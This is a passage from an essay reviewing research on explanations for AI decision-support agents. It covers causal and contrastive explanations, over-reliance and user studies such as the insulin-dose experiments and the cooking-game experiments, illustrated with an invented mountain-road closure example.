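3. In the causal graph, follow the chain from the action to the rewards it leads to.
4. Keep only those features from the path that also lie on this chain, and add the rewards as the agent's goal.
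5. Use a neural network, trained on sequences of the agent's past actions, to predict the distal action.

In one example, the path includes the facts that the agent has four units and one barracks. The finished explanation includes the four units and adds that the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

The researchers point out that an explanation from the causal graph alone shows why an action would be a good idea, rather than why the agent chose it. They added the tree to help explain the agent's choice. But step 4 can remove a test that the decision depended on. Closing the road changes how much snow the ploughs can clear, so snow is on the causal chain from the action to a safe road. Closing the road doesn't change the wind, so step 4 removes the wind from the explanation. The manager would read that the road should close because there are 40 cm of snow and the aim is to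 make the road safe. This reads more like a reason than R1 does, but she would no longer know that the advice depends on the wind, and couldn't use her knowledge that the gauge is faulty. If the wind was only a proxy for a missing plough, step 4 would also have removed the clue that the rule relies on a correlation.

The researchers tested the finished explanations on 90 people in three scenarios: a battle, a search and rescue mission and a building task shared between a person and an agent. They measured how well participants predicted the agent's actions and how satisfied participants were with the explanations, and reported better results than with two earlier kinds. Predicting an agent's actions tests whether people understand its behaviour, but someone could predict a bad policy perfectly. The study doesn't show whether participants could tell good advice from bad.

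### Comparing two futures

Another way to justify an action is to simulate what follows from it. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that lets the user propose an alternative and compare the two outcomes. In its example, an agent crosses a grid while avoiding traps, a forest and a monster. A user might ask why the agent goes up and then right instead of right until it hits a wall and then up.

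The software first turns this alternative into a complete policy. It adds a bonus to the agent's own estimates of future reward:

*Q*_f(*s*, *a*) = *Q*_t(*s*, *a*) + *Q*_I(*s*, *a*)

*Q*_t is what the agent has learned, and *Q*_I favours the actions that the user asked about. The rewards used to train *Q*_I shrink with distance from the present situation, according to the weight

*w* = exp(−(*d*/σ)²)

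Here *d* is the distance, and σ sets how quickly the weight of the user's suggestion falls as *d* grows. The weight is about 0.37 at a distance of σ and close to zero at 3σ. The alternative policy therefore follows the user's suggestion at first and gradually returns to the agent's normal behaviour. This makes the comparison fairer than forcing the agent to follow the suggestion blindly.

The software then uses a model of the environment to simulate both policies for a fixed number of steps. Other models translate the results into terms people understand, such as "in the forest" or "next to the monster", and the designer can mark each outcome as good or bad. The explanation lists either the outcomes under the agent's policy that don't occur under the user's, or all the differences between the two sets of outcomes.

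Suppose the manager asks why she shouldn't just restrict traffic on morning A, a Monday. A simulation might give these results:

| Day | Close on Monday | Restrict on Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Closed | Half the usual traffic |
| Tuesday | Open | Closed, because cars have packed the snow into ice |
| Wednesday | Open | Closed |

The agent could then tell her:

> If you close the road today, the ploughs can clear it and it should open tomorrow. If you only restrict traffic, cars will pack the snow into ice and the road will probably stay closed tomorrow and on Wednesday.

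Unlike the preconditions of R1, this is a justification. She can compare it with what she knows about ice and ploughs, and on Tuesday she can see whether the forecast came true. But the justification depends on the model of the environment. If the model is wrong about how quickly the ploughs work, the reason will be false even though the message is just as fluent.

It also leaves out how the agent weighs one future against another. Suppose an open day earns 10 points, a restricted day 5 and a closed day 0, and each day counts 0.9 times as much as the day before. Closing on Monday then earns 0 + 9 + 8.1 = 17.1 points and restricting earns 5, so closing is better. With the same forecast, if each day counted only 0.3 times as much as the day before, closing would earn 0 + 3 + 0.9 = 3.9 points and restricting would be better. A manager who has to get an ambulance through on Monday may accept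 every line of the table and still reject the advice, because her priorities differ from the agent's.

van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of explanations for the grid and asked which one helped them more. Participants tended to prefer explanations of the agent's whole strategy to explanations of a single action, and liked ample information. The researchers concede that in such a simple grid the best next step was usually obvious, which may have made explanations of one action seem trivial. The study measured preferences, not understanding.

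### When a good record is enough

An engineer might reply that this is too much to require of a rule, since people follow plenty of advice without knowing the mechanism behind it. Clancey himself found that physicians very often couldn't explain why the rules they believed and followed were correct. Some medical rules are only correlations that nobody has explained. He also points out that a causal explanation has no natural end. Explaining the tetracycline rule leads from teeth to bones to the chemistry of the drug, and the reader has to stop somewhere. On this view, the agent should show how often the rule applied in the past, how often it was wrong and on which occasions, and leave the theory to others.

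Following the rule makes sense because the manager can check its record, which is often impossible with a causal story invented after the fact. If R1 fired on 13 past mornings and closing was right on 12 of them, the manager has good grounds to follow it on an ordinary winter morning, whichever explanation about the wind is true.

One error in 13 mornings is an error rate of about 8%, but the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2% to 36%. The errors are also hard to count. If the manager closed the road on all 13 mornings, nobody saw what would have happened with traffic on it, so somebody had to judge afterwards whether each closure was necessary. The absence of an avalanche doesn't prove that a closure was unnecessary.

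The known exception may be more useful than the success rate. If the one unnecessary closure came on the only morning with a south wind, the manager has learned that wind direction may matter, although R1 doesn't test it. On the next morning with a south wind, she should give the 12 successes much less weight.

It is harder to know whether to follow R1 when conditions have changed. Suppose workers built a barrier last summer that keeps drifting snow off the road. If R1 worked because of drifts, its wind test is now much less useful, and she could probably keep the road open in a strong wind. If it worked because wind loads the slopes above with snow, the danger is the same as before and opening the road could kill someone. If the wind was only a sign that the plough was missing, the barrier is irrelevant and she should telephone the next valley to ask whether the plough is free. The 13 mornings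 are the same in all three cases, so she can't tell from the record which action is right.

The agent can at least make the limit of its record visible:

> Close the road, because snow is at least 30 cm (today 40 cm) and wind is at least 50 km/h (today 60 km/h). Closing was right on 12 of the 13 past mornings when this rule applied. The exception was the only morning with a south wind. All 13 mornings were before the new barrier.

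The software can give the last sentence only if someone tells it about the barrier, which none of its three measurements would reveal. After reading that sentence, the manager knows that she needs a reason for the wind test before she can rely on the record, and that she will have to get that reason from somebody who knows the mountain.

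## Whether the explanation improves the decision

The manager can read a true and sufficient reason for the advice and still decide no better than before. Premise 4 is that knowing the reason helps her judge the advice, and testing it requires a record of people's decisions.

Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. People can therefore go wrong in two ways:

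| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She follows it | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| She rejects it | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Researchers often report the share of advice that people follow. That figure is the sum of the top row, so it counts following wrong advice along with following correct advice. Suppose the manager must either close the road or leave it open, and exactly one choice is right each morning. The agent advises her on 90 mornings and is right on 60 of them. The table compares three invented versions of the software.

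| Version | Follows right advice (of 60) | Follows wrong advice (of 30) | Follows advice in total | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 42 | 15 | 57 | 57 |
| Persuasive explanation | 51 | 24 | 75 | 57 |
| Informative explanation | 51 | 6 | 57 | 75 |

With the persuasive explanation, she follows the advice on 18 more mornings, but the advice is wrong on nine of them, so she makes no more right decisions than before. She would have done better by following the advice every morning, which gives 60 right decisions. With the informative explanation, she makes 18 more right decisions than before, although she follows the advice just as often overall.

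With two options, we can work out over-reliance from the totals. If *r* is the share of advice that is right, *F* the share that people follow and *A* the share of decisions that are right, then

share of wrong advice followed = (1 − *r* + *F* − *A*) / (2(1 − *r*))

With the persuasive explanation, people follow (0.333 + 0.833 − 0.633)/0.667 = 80% of the wrong advice, or 24 of the 30 mornings when the advice is wrong. If people follow advice more often and their accuracy stays the same, they must be following more of the wrong advice.

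An explanation deserves credit for better decisions only if it widens the gap between how often people follow correct advice and how often they follow wrong advice. When the agent is nearly always right, following its advice more often helps, but a red banner telling people to obey could have the same effect.

Many designers of explanations have not tested them on users. Anjomshoae and colleagues reviewed 62 papers on explainable agents and robots. *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) reports that 97% of those papers stressed that explanations serve a user need, but 41% did not test their explanations on users.

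### Two experiments with insulin advice

Van der Waa and colleagues ran two experiments, each with 45 people. Participants imagined that they had type 1 diabetes and had to choose an insulin dose before a meal, while a fictitious program advised a higher or lower dose than usual. Each situation listed three of nine possible facts. Alcohol, exercise and illness lowered the dose, while short sleep, heat and tension raised it. Water, caffeine and mood made no difference.

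One group saw the advice with a contrastive rule, which gave the decisive fact and the value at which the advice would have been different. A second group saw the advice with two past situations, one on each side of that value, and a third group saw only the advice. The researchers wrote the rules by hand and invented the program to follow them, so premise 1 held by design.

The first experiment tested understanding. Participants worked through 18 situations with the advice shown. They then predicted the advice for 30 new situations and picked the fact that decided it in each. People who had seen rules were better than either of the other groups at picking the decisive fact (*p* < 0.001), but not significantly better at predicting the advice (*p* = 0.264).

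This is odd, because each fact could change the dose in only one direction. Someone who knows that the temperature was decisive, and remembers that heat raises the dose, can work out what the program advised. Common sense may have been enough to predict the advice. Even people without an explanation picked the decisive fact nearly 70% of the time, compared with 33% by guessing, and van der Waa and colleagues suspect that the situations in their study were too intuitive. A choice between two doses also leaves less room for improvement than a choice among three facts.

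People who had seen rules also had a stronger feeling that they understood the program than people without explanations did (*p* = 0.001). But across all participants, this feeling did not correlate significantly with either correct predictions (−0.007) or correctly chosen facts (0.19) on the tests. A manager who feels that she understands the agent may stop checking it, so a false feeling of understanding could do harm.

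In the second experiment, 45 other people made decisions with a program that was sometimes wrong. The correct dose still depended on the rules of the first experiment, but the program now used the wrong thresholds for three facts:

| Fact | Correct threshold | Program's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Planned exercise | Over 17 minutes | Over 20 minutes |
| Temperature | Over 26 °C | Over 31 °C |
| Expected tension | Over 3 (a little tense) | Over 4 (quite tense) |

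At 28 °C, for example, heat should have raised the dose, but the program's rule for heat did not apply. Participants first practised on 18 situations and learned after each decision whether it had been correct. They then made 30 decisions without feedback, with the advice and any explanation on the screen. The program's advice was right two thirds of the time in both stages.

The rule printed the program's threshold, so a careful reader could have caught the mistakes. Anyone who had learned in practice that the correct threshold was about 26 °C could have noticed that 31 °C was too high. But participants had very little to learn from, because six wrong recommendations covered three faulty thresholds, or about two per threshold if they were evenly spread.

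People who saw rules followed the advice more often than people who saw no explanation (*p* = 0.049), and so did people who saw examples (*p* < 0.001). The share of correct decisions did not differ significantly between the groups (*p* = 0.192). At face value, the explanations were persuasive but not informative. If advice is right two thirds of the time and the share of correct decisions stays constant, each 10-percentage-point increase in following the advice means a 15-point increase in over-reliance.

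The result for rules is fragile, though, because it depends on leaving out one participant who saw rules and followed only a third of the advice. The *p*-value of 0.049 comes from the analysis without that person. The evidence that examples persuade people is much stronger.

The evidence that rules don't improve decisions is weak too. With 15 people in each group, a comparison of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about one standard deviation. Detecting a difference half that size with the same chance would require about 64 people per group. Both groups with explanations made slightly more correct decisions than the group without, so a small benefit fits the data as well as no benefit does.

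Participants were also poor judges of the program's reliability. In the first experiment, the program was always right, but participants estimated on average that it was right 75% of the time. In the second, it was right 67% of the time, and the average estimate was again 75%, even though participants had seen some of its mistakes. Their confidence that they could tell right advice from wrong did not correlate significantly with how many correct decisions they made (*r* = 0.15).

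Van der Waa and colleagues think the explanations failed because they covered single decisions and left out the underlying rationale. The rule gives the temperature boundary but not the reason heat should change the dose. Several participants made the same complaint, and most of those who had seen explanations in the first experiment found them hard to apply to new situations. In the previous section's terms, participants had a trace but wanted a justification. The researchers' account is plausible, but they couldn't test it because no group in either experiment received a causal explanation.

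Another possible cause is the choice of participants. Van der Waa and colleagues recruited people without diabetes because patients differ in what they know and some have misconceptions. This made the experiment cleaner, but it also removed the knowledge that a patient could use to check the rule. The road manager can use R1 to question the advice because she already knows about the faulty gauge. Most participants in the insulin experiments knew only what they had learned in 18 rounds of practice.

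The length of an explanation may also affect reliance. Van der Waa and colleagues cite a study of clinical decision support by Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan (2015), in which people relied too much on the system when explanations included too many factors, and relied on themselves when explanations included too few. If this holds for other kinds of advice, pruning a decision tree's path to a sufficient reason changes both how often people follow the advice and what they learn from it.

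### Flowcharts made from an optimal strategy

Rules seem to help more when people carry them out themselves. In *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies*, Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder (2021) gave people a flowchart of a whole strategy instead of advice on single cases.

The participants played a game in which a monkey climbs a tree along one of six paths. Each path has three stops with hidden gains or losses. Looking at a stop costs $1, so a player has to decide which stops to look at and when to move. In one version of the game, the stops nearest the start hold gains or losses of at most 4 points, while those at the top hold up to 48, so a player should look at the top first.

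The software made the flowcharts as follows:

1. It computed an optimal strategy for looking at stops and recorded 64 games played with it.
2. It sorted the recorded choices into clusters of similar choices.
3. It searched for a short logical formula that described them, with at most five tests joined by "and" in each part.
4. It estimated what a player would score by following the formula. If this fell too far short of the optimal score, it dropped the cluster that the available tests described worst and tried again.
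5. It turned the formula into a tree, and the researchers translated the tests into plain questions.

Dropping clusters deliberately makes the flowchart less faithful to the optimal strategy, which is acceptable as long as the flowchart is simple and scores well. In the version with the big rewards at the top, a player following the flowchart looks at the top stops until a 48 turns up, and then moves. This scores 39.2 points per game, against 40.0 for the optimal strategy. The simplified strategy also comes close in the version with the big rewards near the start (28.5 against 30.1), but loses more where all stops vary equally (7.0 against 9.3).

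Skirzyński and colleagues tested each flowchart on a separate group of people. The table gives medians. Agreement is the share of a person's looks that the flowchart would have recommended.

| Where rewards vary most | People | Agreement, without and with flowchart | Score, without and with flowchart |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the top | 157 | 46.6%, 74.1% | 33.3, 36.8 |
| Near the start | 146 | 44.7%, 65.7% | 22.9, 24.5 |
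| Equally everywhere | 119 | 33.5%, 54.0% | 4.0, 6.2 |

Agreement rose significantly in all three versions. Scores rose significantly in the first and last versions, but not in the second, where the big rewards were near the start (*p* = 0.140). Most people look at the nearest rewards first anyway, which is the right strategy in that version, so they had little to learn from the flowchart.

In a fourth experiment with 440 people, players with a flowchart did better than players who learned after each game whether their first move had been the best one (median scores of 20.1 and 14.3). Again there was no significant difference when the big rewards were near the start. The comparison somewhat favors the flowchart, because it covered where to look, while the feedback was about the monkey's first move. Feedback on each look would have been a fairer comparison.

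These experiments show that people can carry out a learned tree and that doing so improves their decisions, but not that people would choose to follow one. The researchers told the flowchart groups to follow the chart and paid them a bonus for doing so, whereas the other groups earned a bonus for their score. Over-reliance also could not do much damage, because the strategies were close to optimal and the column for wrong advice in the two-by-two table was therefore almost empty.

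### Instructions that people could ignore

Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids*, removed the instruction to obey and changed the format. To use a flowchart, a player has to think of a stop to look at and then work through the questions to see whether the flowchart allows it, whereas step-by-step instructions name the next step.

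In the first experiment, 42 people were asked only to follow the strategy exactly, using either step-by-step instructions or a flowchart. Those with the instructions agreed with the strategy 85.2% of the time, against 68.8% for those with the flowchart (*p* = 0.018). The instructions group also took less time per round, 21 seconds instead of 32.

The researchers had written those instructions by hand, so they built an algorithm to produce them. It identifies which part of the formula held at each step of the recorded games, puts the parts in the order they occurred, and looks for a condition that became true when one part ended and the next began. That condition becomes an "until". Finally, it deletes tests that the recorded games don't support. For the game with big rewards at the top, the resulting instruction is to keep looking at unopened stops at the top until all of them are open or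 the last one opened showed the highest possible value.

The researchers then changed the vocabulary to fit two more realistic tasks and gave the tasks to 109 people, about half of whom received the instructions. In one task, people had to choose the cheapest of three mortgages. Each mortgage had one interest rate for the first year, another for the next five years and a third for the last 25. Participants could look at no more than three of the nine rates. The instructions told them to start with the long-term rates but did not recommend a mortgage.

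People chose the cheapest mortgage 46.8% of the time without instructions and 80.7% of the time with them (*p* < 0.001). Given how the researchers drew the rates, checking all three long-term rates and choosing the lowest would have been right about 95% of the time. The instructions therefore produced most of the possible improvement.

The other task was to plan a cheap journey, where looking up a hotel price cost $10 and prices varied most at the final destinations. People with instructions scored an average of 276 points, and people without them scored 237 (*p* = 0.001). Only 49.8% of the steps taken by people with instructions agreed with the recommended strategy, so they did not simply obey it. The figure was 27.9% for people without instructions.

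This is the best evidence so far that a learned strategy put into words can improve decisions that people are free to make in their own way. But the text included no reasons for the strategy. A red heading labelled it "Advice for scoring a high bonus", and participants read beforehand that the strategy was near-optimal. Becker and colleagues admit that they can't tell whether a participant followed the advice because they understood why distant outcomes matter most or because they thought the experimenters wanted them to.

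Changing the problem while keeping the advice the same could distinguish people who understood the strategy from people who merely complied with it. If the first interest rate applied for 25 years and the last for only one, people who understood the strategy would look at the first column, while those who merely complied would still open the last column and choose a bad mortgage.

### Tips chosen for what people get wrong

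*Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* describes a way to reduce a policy trained by reinforcement learning to a single tip, by searching a set of readable rules for the one that would most improve people's performance. Participants managed a virtual kitchen and tried to keep the total service time short. The tips improved their results and did significantly better than two other kinds of tip. *Improving Human Sequential Decision-Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that such tips also improved performance in a large study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, with two set-ups of the kitchen.

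The rule that describes the policy best may not be the most useful tip, because fidelity doesn't measure which decisions the reader would already get right. Suppose R1 correctly calls for closing the mountain road on 12 mornings each winter, and the manager would have closed it on 11 of them without advice. R2, the rule about warming, correctly calls for closing it on eight other mornings, and she would have closed it on only three of them. R1 describes more of the agent's behaviour, but as a tip it could correct only one decision each winter, while R2 could correct five.

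There is also weak evidence from the kitchen study that participants gained insight from the tips rather than only obeying them, which would have taught them nothing more than the tips contained. Participants who received the tips discovered strategies that the tips did not contain, and became more willing to try strategies that seemed wrong at first.

A tip is a rule, but it isn't the reason for a particular recommendation. The manager would read it before the winter and apply it herself. If the tip said "close when there is heavy snow and fast warming", she would have to notice such a morning without the agent prompting her, and the tip wouldn't help her decide what to do when the agent recommended closing because of the wind.

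### A teammate with a visible tree

People may also need to know an agent's rules in order to work beside it. Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, studied this in a cooking game where a person and an agent prepare soups together. They assigned 50 people to five kinds of teammate, ten people to each:

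- a decision tree that the person could see and edit between rounds;
- a tree that retrained itself between rounds and that the person could see;
- a fixed tree that the person could see;
- the same fixed tree, hidden from the person;
- a neural network, also hidden.

Everyone played four rounds in each of two kitchens. In one kitchen, a barrier forced the partners to pass things to each other. In the other, they could work separately but earned more by combining their ingredients.

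Comparing the two fixed-tree groups is the cleanest test of whether seeing the policy helps, because the agent was identical and only the display differed. Seeing the tree did not directly improve the team's score, but with ten people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The trees also had only two leaves in one kitchen and three in the other, so people could probably work out much of the agent's behaviour by watching it cook.

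In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, teams that could edit the decision tree scored higher than teams that could only see it. Teams with an editable tree and teams whose tree retrained itself both improved significantly from round to round, and people who knew decision trees well improved more than others. No group improved significantly in the other kitchen. Opinions of the editing screen varied widely, with an average usability score of 58 and a standard deviation of 28.

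Chen and colleagues found that people predict an AI better after editing its rules. The cooking study found that editing can also improve what a person and an agent achieve together, but perhaps for a different reason. A person who sees that the agent never passes her a tomato can edit the tree so that the agent does, whereas if she cannot edit the tree, she can only work around the problem. Her edit improves the agent's behavior even if she has not become a better judge of it.

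The hidden network beat all four kinds of tree in the kitchen with the barrier, and did at least as well as the editable tree in the other kitchen. The network was better at the task. With the simulated partners from training, it scored 403 points to the tree's 315 in the first kitchen, and 295 to 171 in the second. Two agents that the researchers programmed to share ingredients by a simple fixed plan scored 408 in the second kitchen, well above any of the human teams.

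Paleja and colleagues point out that working with a teammate differs from weighing advice. Unlike the road manager, who can reject a recommendation, a cook can't reject what her partner has already done. The study therefore provides evidence about coordination but very little about reliance.

### What the reader can do with a reason

All of these explanations involved rules in some form, but people did different things with them.

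| Study | What people saw | Was it a rule? | Better results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Waa and colleagues | Advice with the value at which it would change | Yes, written by hand | Not significantly |
| Skirzyński and colleagues | A flowchart of a whole strategy | Yes, a tree learned from an optimal strategy | In two of three games |
| Becker and colleagues | Step-by-step instructions | A learned rule reworded as a procedure | In both tasks |
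| *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* | One tip | Yes, taken from a learned policy | Yes |
| Paleja and colleagues | A teammate's policy | Yes, a learned tree | Not from seeing it alone |

The clear successes are the flowcharts, the instructions and the tips. In those studies, people learned a better procedure from the software than they would have used by themselves, and they applied it repeatedly. Because the software was nearly always right, or had selected its tip to raise people's performance, they could benefit without asking whether to trust it.

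When an advisory agent explains a single recommendation with a rule, the reader already has the agent's answer, so she gains nothing by following the rule to the same answer. The explanation can improve her decision only if it helps her find the cases where the answer is wrong, and for that she needs a way to challenge the rule. She might be able to check a precondition, for example by measuring the wind herself, or she might know that a threshold is out of date or that the rule leaves out something important.

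Participants in the insulin experiments could hardly check the advice they were given. The facts in each situation were true by definition, and although the thresholds were wrong, people saw only a handful of errors from which to learn the right ones. We can therefore infer little from the result about a patient with 20 years of experience. She might catch more of the mistakes, but she might also overrule good advice because of a misconception.

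The same message can help one reader and mislead another, as an invented example shows. Over one winter, the wind gauge on the mountain road reads too high, and the agent recommends closing the road on 50 mornings. On 30 of them the advice doesn't depend on the wind and is right. On the other 20 it depends on the wind, and it is wrong on eight of those because the true wind is too weak to justify closing. A manager who sees only the advice looks out of the window, overrules four of the eight wrong recommendations and follows all the others, so she makes 46 right decisions.

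Now the agent adds its reason and names the wind only when the advice depends on it. A manager who knows about the gauge measures the wind on those 20 mornings and catches all eight mistakes. One who doesn't know reads "wind is at least 50 km/h (today 60 km/h)", trusts the figure over what she sees, and follows the mistaken advice all eight times.

| | Advice only | Advice with its reason |
|---|---|---|
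| Knows that the gauge reads too high | 46 right decisions | 50 right decisions |
| Doesn't know | 46 right decisions | 42 right decisions |

An experiment with equal numbers of both kinds of manager would show that the reason made no difference on average, although it changed four decisions for each manager. Researchers could avoid missing these changes by giving some participants a relevant fact that the agent lacks, such as a note about the gauge, and counting separately how often each group follows right and wrong advice.
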